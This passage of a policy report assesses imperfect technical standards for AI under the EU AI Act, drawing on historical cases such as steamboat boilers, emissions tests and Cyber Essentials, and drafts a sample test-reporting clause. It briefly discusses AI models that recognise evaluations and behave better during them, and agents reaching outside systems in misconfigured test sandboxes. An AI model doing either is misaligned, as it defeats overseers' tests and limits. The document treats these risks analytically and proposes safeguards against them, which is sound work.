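A weak standard may also take the place of something stronger, and the AI Act makes this a legal problem as well as a political one. Under Article 41, as the European Commission publishes it, citing a weak standard on accuracy would stop the Commission from writing stricter common specifications on the same requirement. The original proposal would also have let the Commission act when existing standards were "insufficient", according to the Council of the EU's *Standards, conformity assessment, certificates, registration* (2021), a set of slides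 on that proposal.

Some critics object to relying on standards at all. *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 17* argues that the EU AI Act's use of technical standards and conformity assessment risks relying too heavily on private governance, at the expense of democratic oversight and fundamental rights. On this view, even a technically better standard could leave too much of the decision to private bodies.

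However, a missing standard does not guarantee stronger public rules. In the EU, the lack of standards helped to weaken the rules, at least for a time. The amending law of July 2026, which postponed the high-risk duties, mentions the delayed preparation of standards in its preamble. A modest standard delivered on time might have removed one of the main arguments for postponement. Voluntary practice can also lead to law. Gupta notes that social media companies set up user complaint procedures before the EU's Digital Services Act made them compulsory.

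### Why the stakes are higher in the EU

A poor voluntary document from NIST mainly affects the companies that choose to use it, though it also has limited weight in court and under a few state laws. A state that finds the document too weak can pass a stricter law without asking NIST to withdraw it.

By contrast, Gornet and Maxwell describe harmonised standards as almost obligatory for companies that want to stay competitive. They use *Fra.Bo*, a 2012 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, to show how a presumption of conformity can make a standard compulsory in practice. One mistake in a cited standard can therefore affect providers across all 27 member states.

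Weak standards could also make it easy for providers of face recognition systems to avoid independent assessment, because those who apply harmonised standards in full may assess their own systems.

The presumption also raises the possible benefit. A careless company that would ignore a NIST guide may follow a harmonised standard to avoid having to defend its own method. In the deployment example, this could lower the failure rate further, but the official recognition could also persuade more organisations to buy the system.

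The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the legal requirements, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. An inspector could therefore argue that a risk management standard that sets no acceptable risk levels does not cover whether a particular risk is acceptable. The provider would reply that the standard's annex lists Article 9 and that the Commission cited the standard. It is unclear who would win. The Commission could avoid much of the dispute by refusing to cite a standard whose annex lists legal requirements that its clauses do not fully cover.

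### What authorities can do about a faulty standard

Suppose the hiring software follows every cited standard but rejects qualified applicants over 60 twice as often as younger ones. Complaints reach a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority has sufficient reason to think the software puts people's rights at risk, it must evaluate the software against the whole Act.

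If the authority finds that the software complies with the Act but is still a risk, it must require the company to remove the risk, after consulting the national body responsible for the rights concerned (European Commission, *Article 82*). The company has to correct every copy it has made available in the EU, and the Commission reviews whether the order was justified. The authority can therefore act on a dangerous product without first proving that the standard was wrong.

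The authority may instead find that the software breaks the Act even though the company followed the standard. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 79* page, the authority then orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the product within 15 working days at most. If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the product in its own country, and must then notify the Commission and the other member states. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79*, the notice must indicate whether the problem comes from shortcomings in a harmonised standard.

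Authorities in other countries have three months to object. If one does, or if the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the measure was justified. If the measure was justified and the standard was at fault, the Commission must start the formal procedure for challenging the standard, according to the European Commission's *Article 81* page. If nobody objects, the national measure stands, but it is less clear that the Commission has to do anything about the standard.

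A member state or the European Parliament can also start that procedure with a formal objection, without waiting for a case against a product. Under Article 11 of the European Union's 2012 regulation on standardisation, the Commission consults experts or a committee before it decides what to do with the citation, and national representatives vote on the decision. The Commission might, for example, restrict the citation so that companies no longer gain a presumption of conformity from a faulty clause on testing by age. It can also ask the standards body to revise the text.

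The Commission has challenged standards before. RAJ Devices' *European Commission formally objects to device and IVD standards* reports that it objected to 11 standards for medical devices and diagnostic tests, including one on risk management. It wanted the standards to be changed, or companies to stop referring to them in their technical documentation.

These powers are useful but slow. Article 11 sets no deadline for a decision, and a rejected applicant cannot start the procedure. Someone also has to notice the pattern first, which is hard when each applicant sees only one rejection. The Commission may be reluctant to withdraw a citation because companies that relied on the standard would lose their presumption of conformity and might have nothing to replace it. But withdrawal would remove one of the obstacles to common specifications.

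### When the argument holds

The argument for an imperfect standard depends first on what would happen without it. Waiting five years for better methods would mean five years of guesswork and perhaps another postponement of the law. But if a better text is only six months away, a weak one could delay it by giving companies and auditors a reason to defend what they have already paid for. The argument is also weaker where regulators already know how to judge the product, as with the narrow medical devices.

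The standard must also prevent more harm than it causes by encouraging extra use. This is more likely if it changes what careless companies do, covers severe failures as well as minor ones, and makes it easy for buyers to see what it leaves out. It should not replace a stronger outside check, as could happen with face recognition.

In the EU, a standard's legal effect has to match its content. A standard that only requires good records can reasonably give a presumption that a company keeps good records. If its annex also lists accuracy as covered, a company can use those records to defend an inaccurate product.

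Finally, someone must be able to correct the standard before companies have spent years following a mistake. That requires reports of failures in real use, a regulator willing to restrict or withdraw its citation, and a committee with a fixed date for the next edition.

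## What happened with imperfect standards in other fields?

Imperfect standards have a mixed record. In 1852 the United States set rules for steamboat boilers, when few people on the rivers knew why boilers exploded. The rules probably prevented more than half of the explosions that would otherwise have happened. But a European test of cars' carbon dioxide emissions misled buyers and regulators for years. By 2014 new cars emitted about 40% more on the road than in their official figures.

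### Two laws on steamboat boilers

Congress passed the first federal safety regulation in 1838, a few months after a boiler explosion on the steamboat Moselle killed 151 people near Cincinnati. Researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had recently spent five years on experiments, some of which involved blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved several popular theories, including the idea that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few steamboat operators knew of it.

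The 1838 steamboat law required a boiler inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria. An inspector's only income from the work was the $5 the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, report that inspections were often perfunctory and sometimes fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn little about whether a boiler would hold just by looking at it. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

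In 1852 Congress passed a stricter law for passenger steamboats. It limited working boiler pressure to 110 pounds per square inch. Once a year, government inspectors tested each boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. They could order changes at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots. The law also required safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. Boat owners on the western rivers wanted the inspection system changed, partly so that the government would pay for it.

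The table shows how often boilers exploded on those rivers. Each rate is a simple average of the annual figures in the paper.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles |
| --- | --- |
| 1825–1829 | 44.5 |
| 1833–1837, before the first law | 22.5 |
| 1839–1843, after the first law | 10.1 |
| 1848–1852, before the second law took effect | 8.2 |
| 1853–1857, after the second law | 2.4 |

The explosion rate was lower just after each law than just before it, but that alone doesn't show that the laws worked. The rate had already halved before 1838, as builders improved their boilers and crews gained experience. Langlois and colleagues therefore estimated how the rate depended on the date, the age of the fleet and the crowding on the boats, and checked whether it shifted when each law came in. They found no statistically significant effect for the 1838 law but a clear one for the 1852 law.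 Between 1853 and 1860 there were about 2.4 explosions per billion person-miles, 63% fewer than the roughly 6.4 expected if the earlier pattern had continued.

This is good evidence for a nineteenth-century law, but it comes from a first draft with only 36 annual observations. The draft also miscalculates one of its tests of whether 1852 was a turning point. Its inputs give a statistic of about 3.9, not 5.3, though this still exceeds the 2.7 needed for significance. Better equipment also spread in the years just before the law, including a pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat was docked, when most explosions happened. The law's apparent benefit then shrank. In 1853 there were 77% fewer explosions than projected, but in 1860 there were 42% fewer. The law may have partly brought forward improvements that were coming anyway.

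The paper suggests that federal research on boilers may have done more for safety than regulation did. This is possible, but only the historical account supports it, because the statistical model includes no measure of research.

Steamboat owners in 1852, like today's AI developers, sold a product whose failures they could not fully explain. But the inspectors could test a boiler without knowing what causes explosions, because a boiler that holds at 165 pounds of pressure will probably hold at 110. Nobody has an equivalent test for hiring software. The software's mistakes are also harder to notice than a burst boiler, since a qualified applicant whom it rejects may never learn that it made one.

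### The boiler code of 1914

Factory boilers remained dangerous for much longer. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 explosions in 1880 and more than 2,000 in the decade that followed. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, published in 1881, gives a higher figure for 1880, with 170 explosions and 259 people killed, based on an insurer's records.

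In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted a short set of rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed with a national code. The code, whose first edition is dated 1914, set requirements for building stationary boilers and limited the pressure at which owners could run them. Some manufacturers opposed the pressure limits, and one Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The code was a private document until legislatures adopted it. According to ASME, 49 American states and every Canadian province have since written parts of it into law.

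The people who wrote the boiler code knew far more about their subject than anyone writing an AI standard does today. An insurance company drew up boiler standards in 1888, and the manufacturers' association adopted them a year later (Brennan, *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*). The code could therefore build on more than 25 years of written practice.

ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code "outstanding" but gives no figures. ACHR News, a trade publication, reported 127 deaths from boiler and pressure vessel accidents in the ten years to about 2001, or just under 13 a year. That is about 95% below the American total for 1880, even though the later figure covers a wider range of equipment. But two figures 120 years apart do not show when deaths fell or how much of the fall was due to the code.

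Several other things were making boilers safer at the same time. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written about a year after the code was published, reports that inspectors found roughly 1.69 million boiler defects between 1906 and 1915 and classed a little over 10% of them as dangerous. Insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspections because preventing an explosion cost less than paying for one. States were also passing workers' compensation laws, which gave factory owners another reason to look after their boilers. Brennan's chronology adds changes in technology, such as the replacement of wrought iron plates with steel and, in the 1930s, X-ray examination of welds.

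Railway locomotives offer a slightly better comparison because most had no boiler insurance, so insurers' inspections can't explain much of any improvement. A few years before Fitch wrote, a federal agency had begun to require its approval for the design, construction and inspection of locomotive boilers. He saw "a noticeable decrease" in explosions, but he had only a year or two of statistics and gave no counts. The decrease suggests that compulsory inspection helped, but it is little evidence about ASME's code, which was for stationary boilers.

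The code's clearest benefit was to make conflicting local rules more consistent. State officials founded a national board of inspectors in 1919 with the motto "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". Before that, a manufacturer could need a separate mark for each state, and one official described a boiler with 22 of them. AI companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws could benefit from a shared standard in the same way, even if it didn't make AI safer.

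ASME also kept revising the code, which grew from 114 small pages in the first edition to more than 16,000 larger ones in the 2001 edition. The code includes a procedure for approving materials and methods that its existing rules do not cover, so an engineer with a new design does not have to wait for a full revision.

### The car test that drifted from the road

European car makers measure a new model's carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory, where the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Until 2017 most used the New European Driving Cycle, a detailed test-method standard whose shared use made cars easy to compare. But its results did not transfer well to real driving. *From Laboratory to Road* (2014), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, notes that the test's designers had never meant it to measure average emissions, and that manufacturers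 appeared to be using flexibilities in the rules to get lower results.

One flexibility in the test was how manufacturers measured "road load", the resistance from air and tyres that the laboratory equipment has to imitate. If a manufacturer measures it under unusually favourable conditions, the equipment applies less resistance and the car emits less in the test. ICCT (2015) lists road load among four main reasons for unrealistic results. It estimates that the gap between official and real emissions grew from 8% for cars built in 2001 to about 40% in 2014 (36% for private cars and 45% for company cars).

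A growing gap between official and on-road emissions can hide a lack of progress. Suppose the official figure for a typical car fell from 170 to 120 grams per kilometre between 2001 and 2014, a cut of 29%. If on-road emissions were 8% above the official figure in 2001 and 40% above it in 2014, they would have fallen from about 184 to 168 grams, or less than 9%. The official cut would have been more than three times the real one.

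The evidence that official and real emissions diverged is strong, because records from several countries show the same divergence. It is less clear how much of the gap's growth came from manufacturers preparing for the test, because driving habits and equipment also changed. The 2014 report stressed that it was not accusing the industry of breaking the rules.

Volkswagen broke emissions standards by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised official tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. The fraud concerned nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, rather than carbon dioxide. According to Clean Energy Wire (2024), the scandal became public in 2015 after an ICCT analysis. The EU has since added a test for nitrogen oxides on public roads, which makes it harder for software to detect a test.

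The Volkswagen case is the closest of these to the problem of AI models that recognise when they are being evaluated. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the deception into the software, where investigators could find it. A language model might learn to behave better during tests without anyone intending it, and its developer could not find the cause by reading a few lines of code.

The EU replaced the old carbon dioxide test in 2017 with one with more varied driving. The 2014 report was already discussing the new test, although Clean Energy Wire presents the change as a response to the scandal. For cars built in 2018, ICCT (2024) puts the gap at 32.7% under the old test and 7.7% under the new one. An earlier ICCT paper estimated about 14% for the new test in the same year, so the figures are imprecise, but both papers show a large improvement.

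By 2022 the gap had grown again, to 14.1%. ICCT calculates that official emissions fell by about 7.3% between 2018 and 2022, while emissions on the road fell by only 2.3%. These estimates rely on drivers who chose to record their fuel use on a German website. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, used fuel-card records from the Netherlands and found instead that the gap for petrol and diesel cars shrank until 2022 and then widened. The results may differ because the two sets of drivers are different.

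Better records now exist because cars carry devices that log how much fuel they burn, and EU rules require manufacturers to collect and report the data. According to the European Environment Agency, the European Commission compares these data with the official values to check whether the test still represents real driving. In data for 2021 to 2023, ICCT finds that the gap between the two widened modestly for cars with combustion engines and most for plug-in hybrids. A plug-in hybrid's emissions depend heavily on how often its owner charges it, much as the harm from hiring software depends on how recruiters use its rankings.

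### A basic certificate for cybersecurity

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common attacks from the internet. Security specialists knew that many of these attacks exploited simple weaknesses, so the scheme requires five sets of technical controls, which include keeping software up to date and limiting who can use accounts. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and has its answers verified. The "Plus" version adds independent testing. Organisations have to renew their certificates every year.

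The controls seem to work. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's technology department commissioned from a consultancy, cites a 2015 study in which the controls mitigated 99% of the weaknesses examined, all of which attackers could exploit over the internet. The study shows the effect of applying the controls properly, but not whether certification makes organisations do so.

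The government's main evidence on that point comes from insurance claims. The evaluation cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. The NCSC, the government's cybersecurity centre, later gave a figure of 92% from the company that provides the insurance bundled with certification. In a 2024 speech, the minister Feryal Clark said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security, and a later government campaign also described the figure as proof.

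The figure doesn't prove this, because careful organisations are more likely to join. Suppose careful firms make a claim in 1% of years and careless firms in 10%, and the certificate has no effect on either. If every certified firm is careful but only a fifth of the others are, uncertified firms will claim in 8.2% of years. Certified firms would then make 88% fewer claims even though the scheme had prevented none. This example assumes careless firms are ten times as likely to claim, which may be too extreme, so the certificate probably does some good, but we can't tell how much from the claims data alone.

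DSIT's evaluation suggests that users of the scheme may be "more predisposed" to good security, and the users themselves thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without it. They also rated their concern about attacks at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never held the certificate.

Researchers could estimate the effect more accurately by following the same firms before and after their first certificate, or by offering free certification to firms chosen at random. They could also study firms that joined because government contracts required it, which 35% of users in the evaluation's survey gave as their main reason for first joining. Those firms did not volunteer out of caution, but they may differ in other ways from firms that don't sell to the government.

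The evaluation's survey included 53 organisations that were certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but not under Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42%, or about 22, had passed an audit of how they managed security but said they met only some of the five sets of basic controls in Cyber Essentials. The sample is small, the answers are self-reported, and an organisation can legitimately decide that it needs different controls. The result is still directly relevant to EN 18286, the EU's first AI standard, which is mainly a process standard like ISO 27001.

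The survey also shows that certificates can replace other checks. Just under half of users spent less time examining a supplier that had the certificate, and 61% were more likely to choose such a supplier. This saves time if the certificate is reliable, but otherwise it gives buyers false reassurance.

The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of the more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024. Even if these organisations were otherwise typical and certification prevented 80% of their claims, it would have reduced the national total by only about 0.5%.

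A voluntary certificate for AI management, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001, would raise the same statistical problem. If certified AI companies have fewer incidents, buyers will not know whether certification made them more careful or whether careful companies were more likely to get certified. AI also lacks an agreed list of basic controls that prevent most common failures, except in areas such as cybersecurity, where developers can use an existing one.

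### What separated the standards that worked

Outside inspection did not guarantee success. Under the 1838 steamboat law, judges appointed the inspectors, but the inspectors had no criteria or required test, and the boat's owner paid them. The 1852 law changed all of this at once, so the explosion rates cannot show which change mattered most, although Langlois and colleagues particularly credit the pressure test. The annual audits in Illinois will share some weaknesses of the 1838 inspections, because the developer hires the auditor and writes most of the criteria.

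Other industries have tried to make inspections more consistent. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues draw lessons for AI from workshops on banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices in *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023). They want the US government to commission an independent study on who should accredit the organisations that certify AI systems. They also describe an alternative to letting companies set every limit themselves, which is to let them choose within a fixed range. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, does this with the buffer the largest banks hold against bankruptcy.

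Whether a test was harder or easier than real use seems to have mattered more than whether an outsider ran it. The 1852 law required boilers to be tested at a higher pressure than they would meet on the river, so a boiler that passed had a margin for error. The old European car test was gentler than ordinary driving, and manufacturers had reason to make it gentler still. An AI test that uses polite, typical questions resembles the car test. One in which skilled attackers use the strongest available tools is closer to the boiler test, although attackers can't raise the difficulty by a known amount, as an inspector can by raising the water pressure.

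Failure reports helped people discover that a standard was not working, but they did not fix it. Newspapers reported steamboat explosions, but Congress still took 14 years to replace the 1838 law. Researchers could not detect the problem with the EU's car fuel test from a single vehicle, so they had to use thousands of drivers' fuel records. The gap between official and actual fuel use had reached about 40% three years before the EU changed the test. The data that manufacturers now report should make any new gap easier to see. AI developers mostly keep such records private.

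The evidence for revising standards is stronger. The second steamboat law and the second car test both did much better than the versions they replaced because each addressed a known weakness. Neither case shows whether setting a revision date in advance would have brought the change sooner. The car test also suggests that one revision may not be enough, since the gap between the new test's results and real-world driving was widening again within a few years.

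Narayanan and colleagues recommend that standards bodies meet twice a year to discuss topics including how well their standards work. They also recommend that NIST support test facilities for monitoring AI standards. Such checks could reveal a problem early, but someone would still have to change the rules. Speakers at the workshop on workplace safety said the American regulator can take 10 to 12 years to issue a new standard.

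## What could a committee write well within two years?

The Commission originally gave JTC 21 about two years to write all its standards. In the same time, a committee could write good standards on how companies describe their AI systems, keep logs, report tests and secure the places where the systems run. It probably could not set a sound limit on dangerous behaviour, though it could make companies state their own limits in a form that an inspector can check.

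| Subject, most ready first | What exists | What is missing | Could an inspector check it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary and documentation | Published international standards and draft templates | A minimum content for every document | Yes for completeness, less easily for truth |
| Logging and incident records | Two advanced drafts | An agreed format for incident reports | Yes, by causing an event and looking for it in the log |
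| Running and reporting tests | Guidance from a ten-member international network, and a reporting checklist | Binding wording, and methods for agents and red teams | Yes for the report, partly for the test |
| Security of models and test environments | Ordinary computer security controls | Requirements specific to AI | Mostly, by trying to get past the controls |
| Limits on dangerous behaviour | Companies' own thresholds | A known link between test scores and harm | Only against the company's own limit |

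The ranking reflects how much agreed text exists and how easily an outsider can check compliance. Ranking by how much harm a standard could prevent might put the last row first.

### Descriptions and logs

Much of the vocabulary already exists. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, counts 44 published standards from the international AI subcommittee and 18 from JTC 21. They include one from 2022 on AI concepts and terms and one from 2025 that classifies the information a provider can give about a system.

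Providers still have no agreed minimum for what to disclose. NIST's draft template for describing a model requires only identification. A committee could add two required fields, for test results and known limitations. An inspector could see within minutes whether a provider had filled them in, but would need the logs or a new test to check whether the entries were true.

Logging is less finished but more useful. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the European draft on logging, applies to every sector. It requires providers to log events that help explain hazardous situations, show that someone may have substantially changed the system, or help the provider and the user monitor it. It also covers log retention and protection, with extra rules for remote biometric identification. JTC 21 has moved transparency and human oversight out of this draft into separate parts. The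 transparency part now has the number prEN 18229-2, which the accuracy draft used to have.

Bisconti and Galisai list the fields they want in a log, including inputs, outputs, the model's version, the data it consulted and any outside tools it used. If the hiring software sent a rejection email by mistake, these fields would show which version sent it and on what information. An inspector could submit a made-up application and ask the provider for the log entry. Standards for incident reports are further behind. The international subcommittee is still developing one on what the reports should contain, so two companies can describe the same kind of failure in ways that are hard to compare.

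The European logging draft went out for enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, which gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. The international logging standard had reached its final-draft stage by early June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), and its European version should follow in June 2027. If the Commission takes three months to cite the European standard, as it did with EN 18286, providers will have about three months to apply it before the high-risk duties begin.

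### How to run and report a test

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most widely agreed guidance on testing. The network's ten members include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests graded by software, often another AI model.

Evaluators often adjust their instructions to a model until it performs well and then report its score on the same questions, which makes the score too high. The guidance therefore suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping the rest for the final score. On a test with 500 questions, that leaves only 100 to 150, so the final score is less precise. For very large tests, the guidance allows a smaller share for adjustment.

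Evaluators should also run several trials per question, compare the automatic grader with human graders on a sample, and keep full logs. But the guidance doesn't cover red teams, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret the results.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Among other things, a report should give the number of questions, the exact model version, the number of runs and the safeguards active during the test. If publishing a detail could help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body instead, and that body confirms in the report that it has seen the detail. The checklist measures the quality of the report rather than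 the test, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a poor test.

Companies will still need different tests for different purposes. NIST has a programme that keeps its test data secret so that developers cannot train on it, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST has also drafted a method for organisations to build their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A shared secret test makes products easier to compare, while a company's own test can fit its use more closely. A committee could write one reporting standard that covers both kinds of test.

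### Security and test environments

Security standards can borrow from ordinary computer security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, uses the example of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model. A rule to "adequately protect" the weights gives an inspector little to check. The agenda instead recommends specific controls with measurable properties, such as encryption, access limits, and a separate network for the weights.

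The official work is at an earlier stage. JTC 21's cybersecurity standard was still a draft in July 2026. In March, NIST (2026) listed technical standards for high-security AI data centres among its tasks, and its slides from April describe work on identifying AI agents and controlling what they may access.

Test environments are a good subject for an early standard, because several companies reported in 2026 that agents had reached outside systems during misconfigured tests. A short standard could require a company to block all outside connections by default, list every exception, and try a forbidden connection before each test. It could also require a network traffic record that the agent cannot alter, and a named person with the power to stop the test. An inspector could try the forbidden connection again and read the record. This would catch a misconfigured barrier, but a capable agent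 might still find a flaw unknown to the testers.

### Limits on dangerous behaviour

A committee could not justify a numerical limit on dangerous behaviour within two years, because test scores still don't predict harm in real use well enough. McCaslin and colleagues see more agreement on thresholds for chemical and biological capabilities than for many other dangers, so a committee might start with those capabilities.

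In the meantime, the committee could turn one item of their checklist into a requirement. Before testing, a developer would have to state which results would show that its model had a dangerous capability and which would rule it out. The committee could also require the developer to say what it would do in each case. An inspector could then catch a developer that moved its threshold after seeing the score, though not one that set a lax threshold from the start.

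### A common base with limits for each sector

Bisconti and Galisai's layered design puts the limits in a separate document for each sector, called a profile, rather than in the horizontal standard. For a system that helps decide which patients need care first, the profile would set the minimum shares of ill and of healthy people that the system must classify correctly when the disease's prevalence is within a stated range. A profile for railways could use the same tests with different limits.

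Tamponi and colleagues also favour layered standards, because they judge that the current and planned robustness standards would not satisfy the Commission's request. They found little evidence of work on specifications for individual sectors, and many of the people qualified to write them may already be busy with the horizontal standards.

Layered standards also give a company more documents to read. The European logging draft makes at least parts of three other standards compulsory, and JTC 21 had finished only one of them, EN 18286, by July 2026. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards. Schiff doubts that many organisations follow such chains of references properly, and suggests that companies start with one "good enough" general framework, then add standards for their sector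 and practical tools as needed.

Schiff's advice helps a company choose among voluntary standards, but a provider that wants the full presumption of conformity can't choose which clauses to follow. A committee with two years could keep the burden down by finishing the horizontal text and one or two profiles. Medical imaging is a good candidate for a profile because regulators already have experience with such products.

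### Stable results instead of identical ones

Bisconti and Galisai's definition of reproducibility requires a stable error rate but allows the output to vary. The International Network's guidance gives a practical reason to allow variation. A model's answers can vary even when evaluators turn off its deliberate randomness, because of how the company running it groups requests together.

This approach costs more because laboratories have to repeat the test. Three ways of wording a CV, two levels of server load and two types of hardware make 12 combinations, so at 2,000 trials each, a laboratory needs 24,000 trials instead of 2,000. A committee also has to specify which conditions to vary and how much change to allow, or a provider could vary only the conditions that make no difference to its product. The horizontal standard could list the conditions, and each profile could set the permitted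 change.

### An argument that an assessor can challenge

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), companies already use such cases in aerospace, railways, cars and healthcare.

For the hiring software, the main claim might be that it wrongly rejects fewer than 0.5% of qualified applicants. Four smaller claims could support it: the error rate in the test was low enough, the test CVs resembled real ones, the graders noticed the mistakes, and the provider tested the version it sells. Each would need its own evidence. For the second, this could be a comparison between the test CVs and last year's applications. An assessor who doubted that the test CVs were realistic could challenge that claim without rejecting the whole file.

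*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for safety cases, including for systems that change often and for tasks with no agreed right answer. The paper applies them to a government system that evaluates bids for public contracts. It lists reproducible testing among the unsolved problems, so a well-structured safety case can still rest on a result that another laboratory could not repeat.

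An assurance case also depends on an assessor with enough expertise to notice a missing step, because the provider who writes the argument has an interest in making it persuasive. Bisconti and Galisai expect good templates to take time and repeated trials across many products and sectors. Within two years, a committee could probably require providers to follow a basic structure and update the case whenever the model changes. Rules for judging whether an argument is strong enough would take longer.

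### A date for the next edition

Schiff proposes that standards bodies publish interim versions of AI standards every six or 12 months, with a rapid-response taskforce to watch for new risks and draft changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, supports frequent updates because new ways to attack AI systems constantly appear. It adds that insurers need standards that are current and detailed enough to help them set their terms.

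Frequent editions would be awkward in the EU because the Commission must cite each new edition before it can give a presumption of conformity. If the Commission again took three months to do this, an edition that lasted six months would have legal effect for only three. Companies would also have to keep changing their procedures. Schiff accepts that constant updating can make standards less rigorous and predictable.

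A committee could keep the list of known attacks, which changes quickly, separate from the duties in the standard. It could update the list every six months and review the duties every two years, on a date printed in the standard. Companies need to know when the rules will change, so a fixed date would be more useful to them than CEN and CENELEC's promise to start on the next version immediately.

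### Starting from a public draft

A committee can save time by starting from a text that others have already criticised, as NIST intends with its zero drafts. On 30 January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance on automated tests, which was open for comment until 31 March. By July, the ten-member network had published its own guidance, building on that draft.

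That is very quick for an international text, but the network produced non-binding guidance, mostly about what evaluators "should" do. A committee would have to decide which recommendations become requirements, written with "shall", and companies that hardly objected to a recommendation may oppose making it binding.

Whoever writes the first draft also influences what the committee discusses. NIST's draft reflects its experience of testing advanced models with leading American AI organisations, so it may suit those organisations better than it suits the maker of the hiring software. NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments it received, which makes it harder to see whose objections changed the text.

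### A sample clause

The following invented clause shows how precise a standard on reporting tests could be. It draws on the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues and on the network's guidance.

> A provider that reports a failure rate shall state:
>
> (a) what counts as a failure, and who or what judged each trial;
>
> (b) where the test cases came from, how the provider chose them, and whether anyone used them to develop the system;
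>
> (c) the number of different test cases, the number of trials on each, the number of failures, and any trials the provider left out, and why;
>
> (d) a 95% confidence interval, using the exact binomial method or another that the provider justifies;
>
> (e) the exact software version, its settings and the safeguards active during the test;
>
> (f) known gaps, including users, inputs and conditions the test did not cover, and when the provider plans to test them.
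>
> The provider shall keep the test cases and logs so that an inspector can repeat the test.

Suppose the hiring software screens applicants for nursing jobs and removes anyone without a valid licence. The provider defines a failure as removing someone whose CV shows a valid licence. It tests version 4.2 once on each of 2,000 CVs from licensed nurses, and the software wrongly removes two. The provider lists scanned CVs and CVs in languages other than English as gaps in the test.

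The observed failure rate is 2 ÷ 2,000, or 0.1%. The upper end of the confidence interval is the rate p at which two or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^2000 + 2000p(1 − p)^1999 + 1,999,000p²(1 − p)^1998 = 0.025

The upper end of the interval is about 0.36%. The lower end is about 0.012%, the rate at which two or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time.

The clause specifies a method because common shortcuts are unreliable when failures are rare. The textbook formula would give an interval from −0.04% to 0.24%, whose lower end is impossible and whose upper end is too low. NIST warns that some ways of calculating benchmark scores give invalid estimates of uncertainty.

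### What an inspector could conclude

If a hiring profile set the limit at 0.5%, the test would support the provider's claim to meet it, because the whole interval is below that limit. If the limit were 0.2%, the inspector could not tell whether the provider met it, even though the observed rate is 0.1%. At the same observed rate, the provider would need about 8,000 trials to bring the upper end of the interval below 0.2%.

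The inspector could also estimate that if 40,000 licensed nurses with similar CVs applied through the software in a year, it would wrongly remove about 5 to 144 of them.

A second laboratory could test the same version on 2,000 new CVs chosen in the same way. Five failures would be unremarkable, but ten would be a reason to investigate, because two laboratories measuring the same failure rate would get results at least that far apart only about 4% of the time.

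But the inspector could not conclude anything about scanned CVs, CVs in other languages or version 4.3. The result also would not show whether wrongly removing 144 nurses a year is acceptable.

The average could also hide a higher failure rate in one group. Suppose both failures involved nurses with foreign licences, and only 40 of the 2,000 CVs came from such nurses. Their observed failure rate would be 5%, with an interval from 0.6% to 17%. The clause doesn't require separate results for each group, so the inspector would have to find this in the logs. A hiring profile could require them.

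Part (c) guards against another misleading result. If the provider had run 200 CVs ten times each, it could still report 2,000 trials. If both failures came from the same CV, one CV in 200 would have caused failures, and the true share of such CVs could be as high as 2.8%.

### Would easy subjects crowd out important ones?

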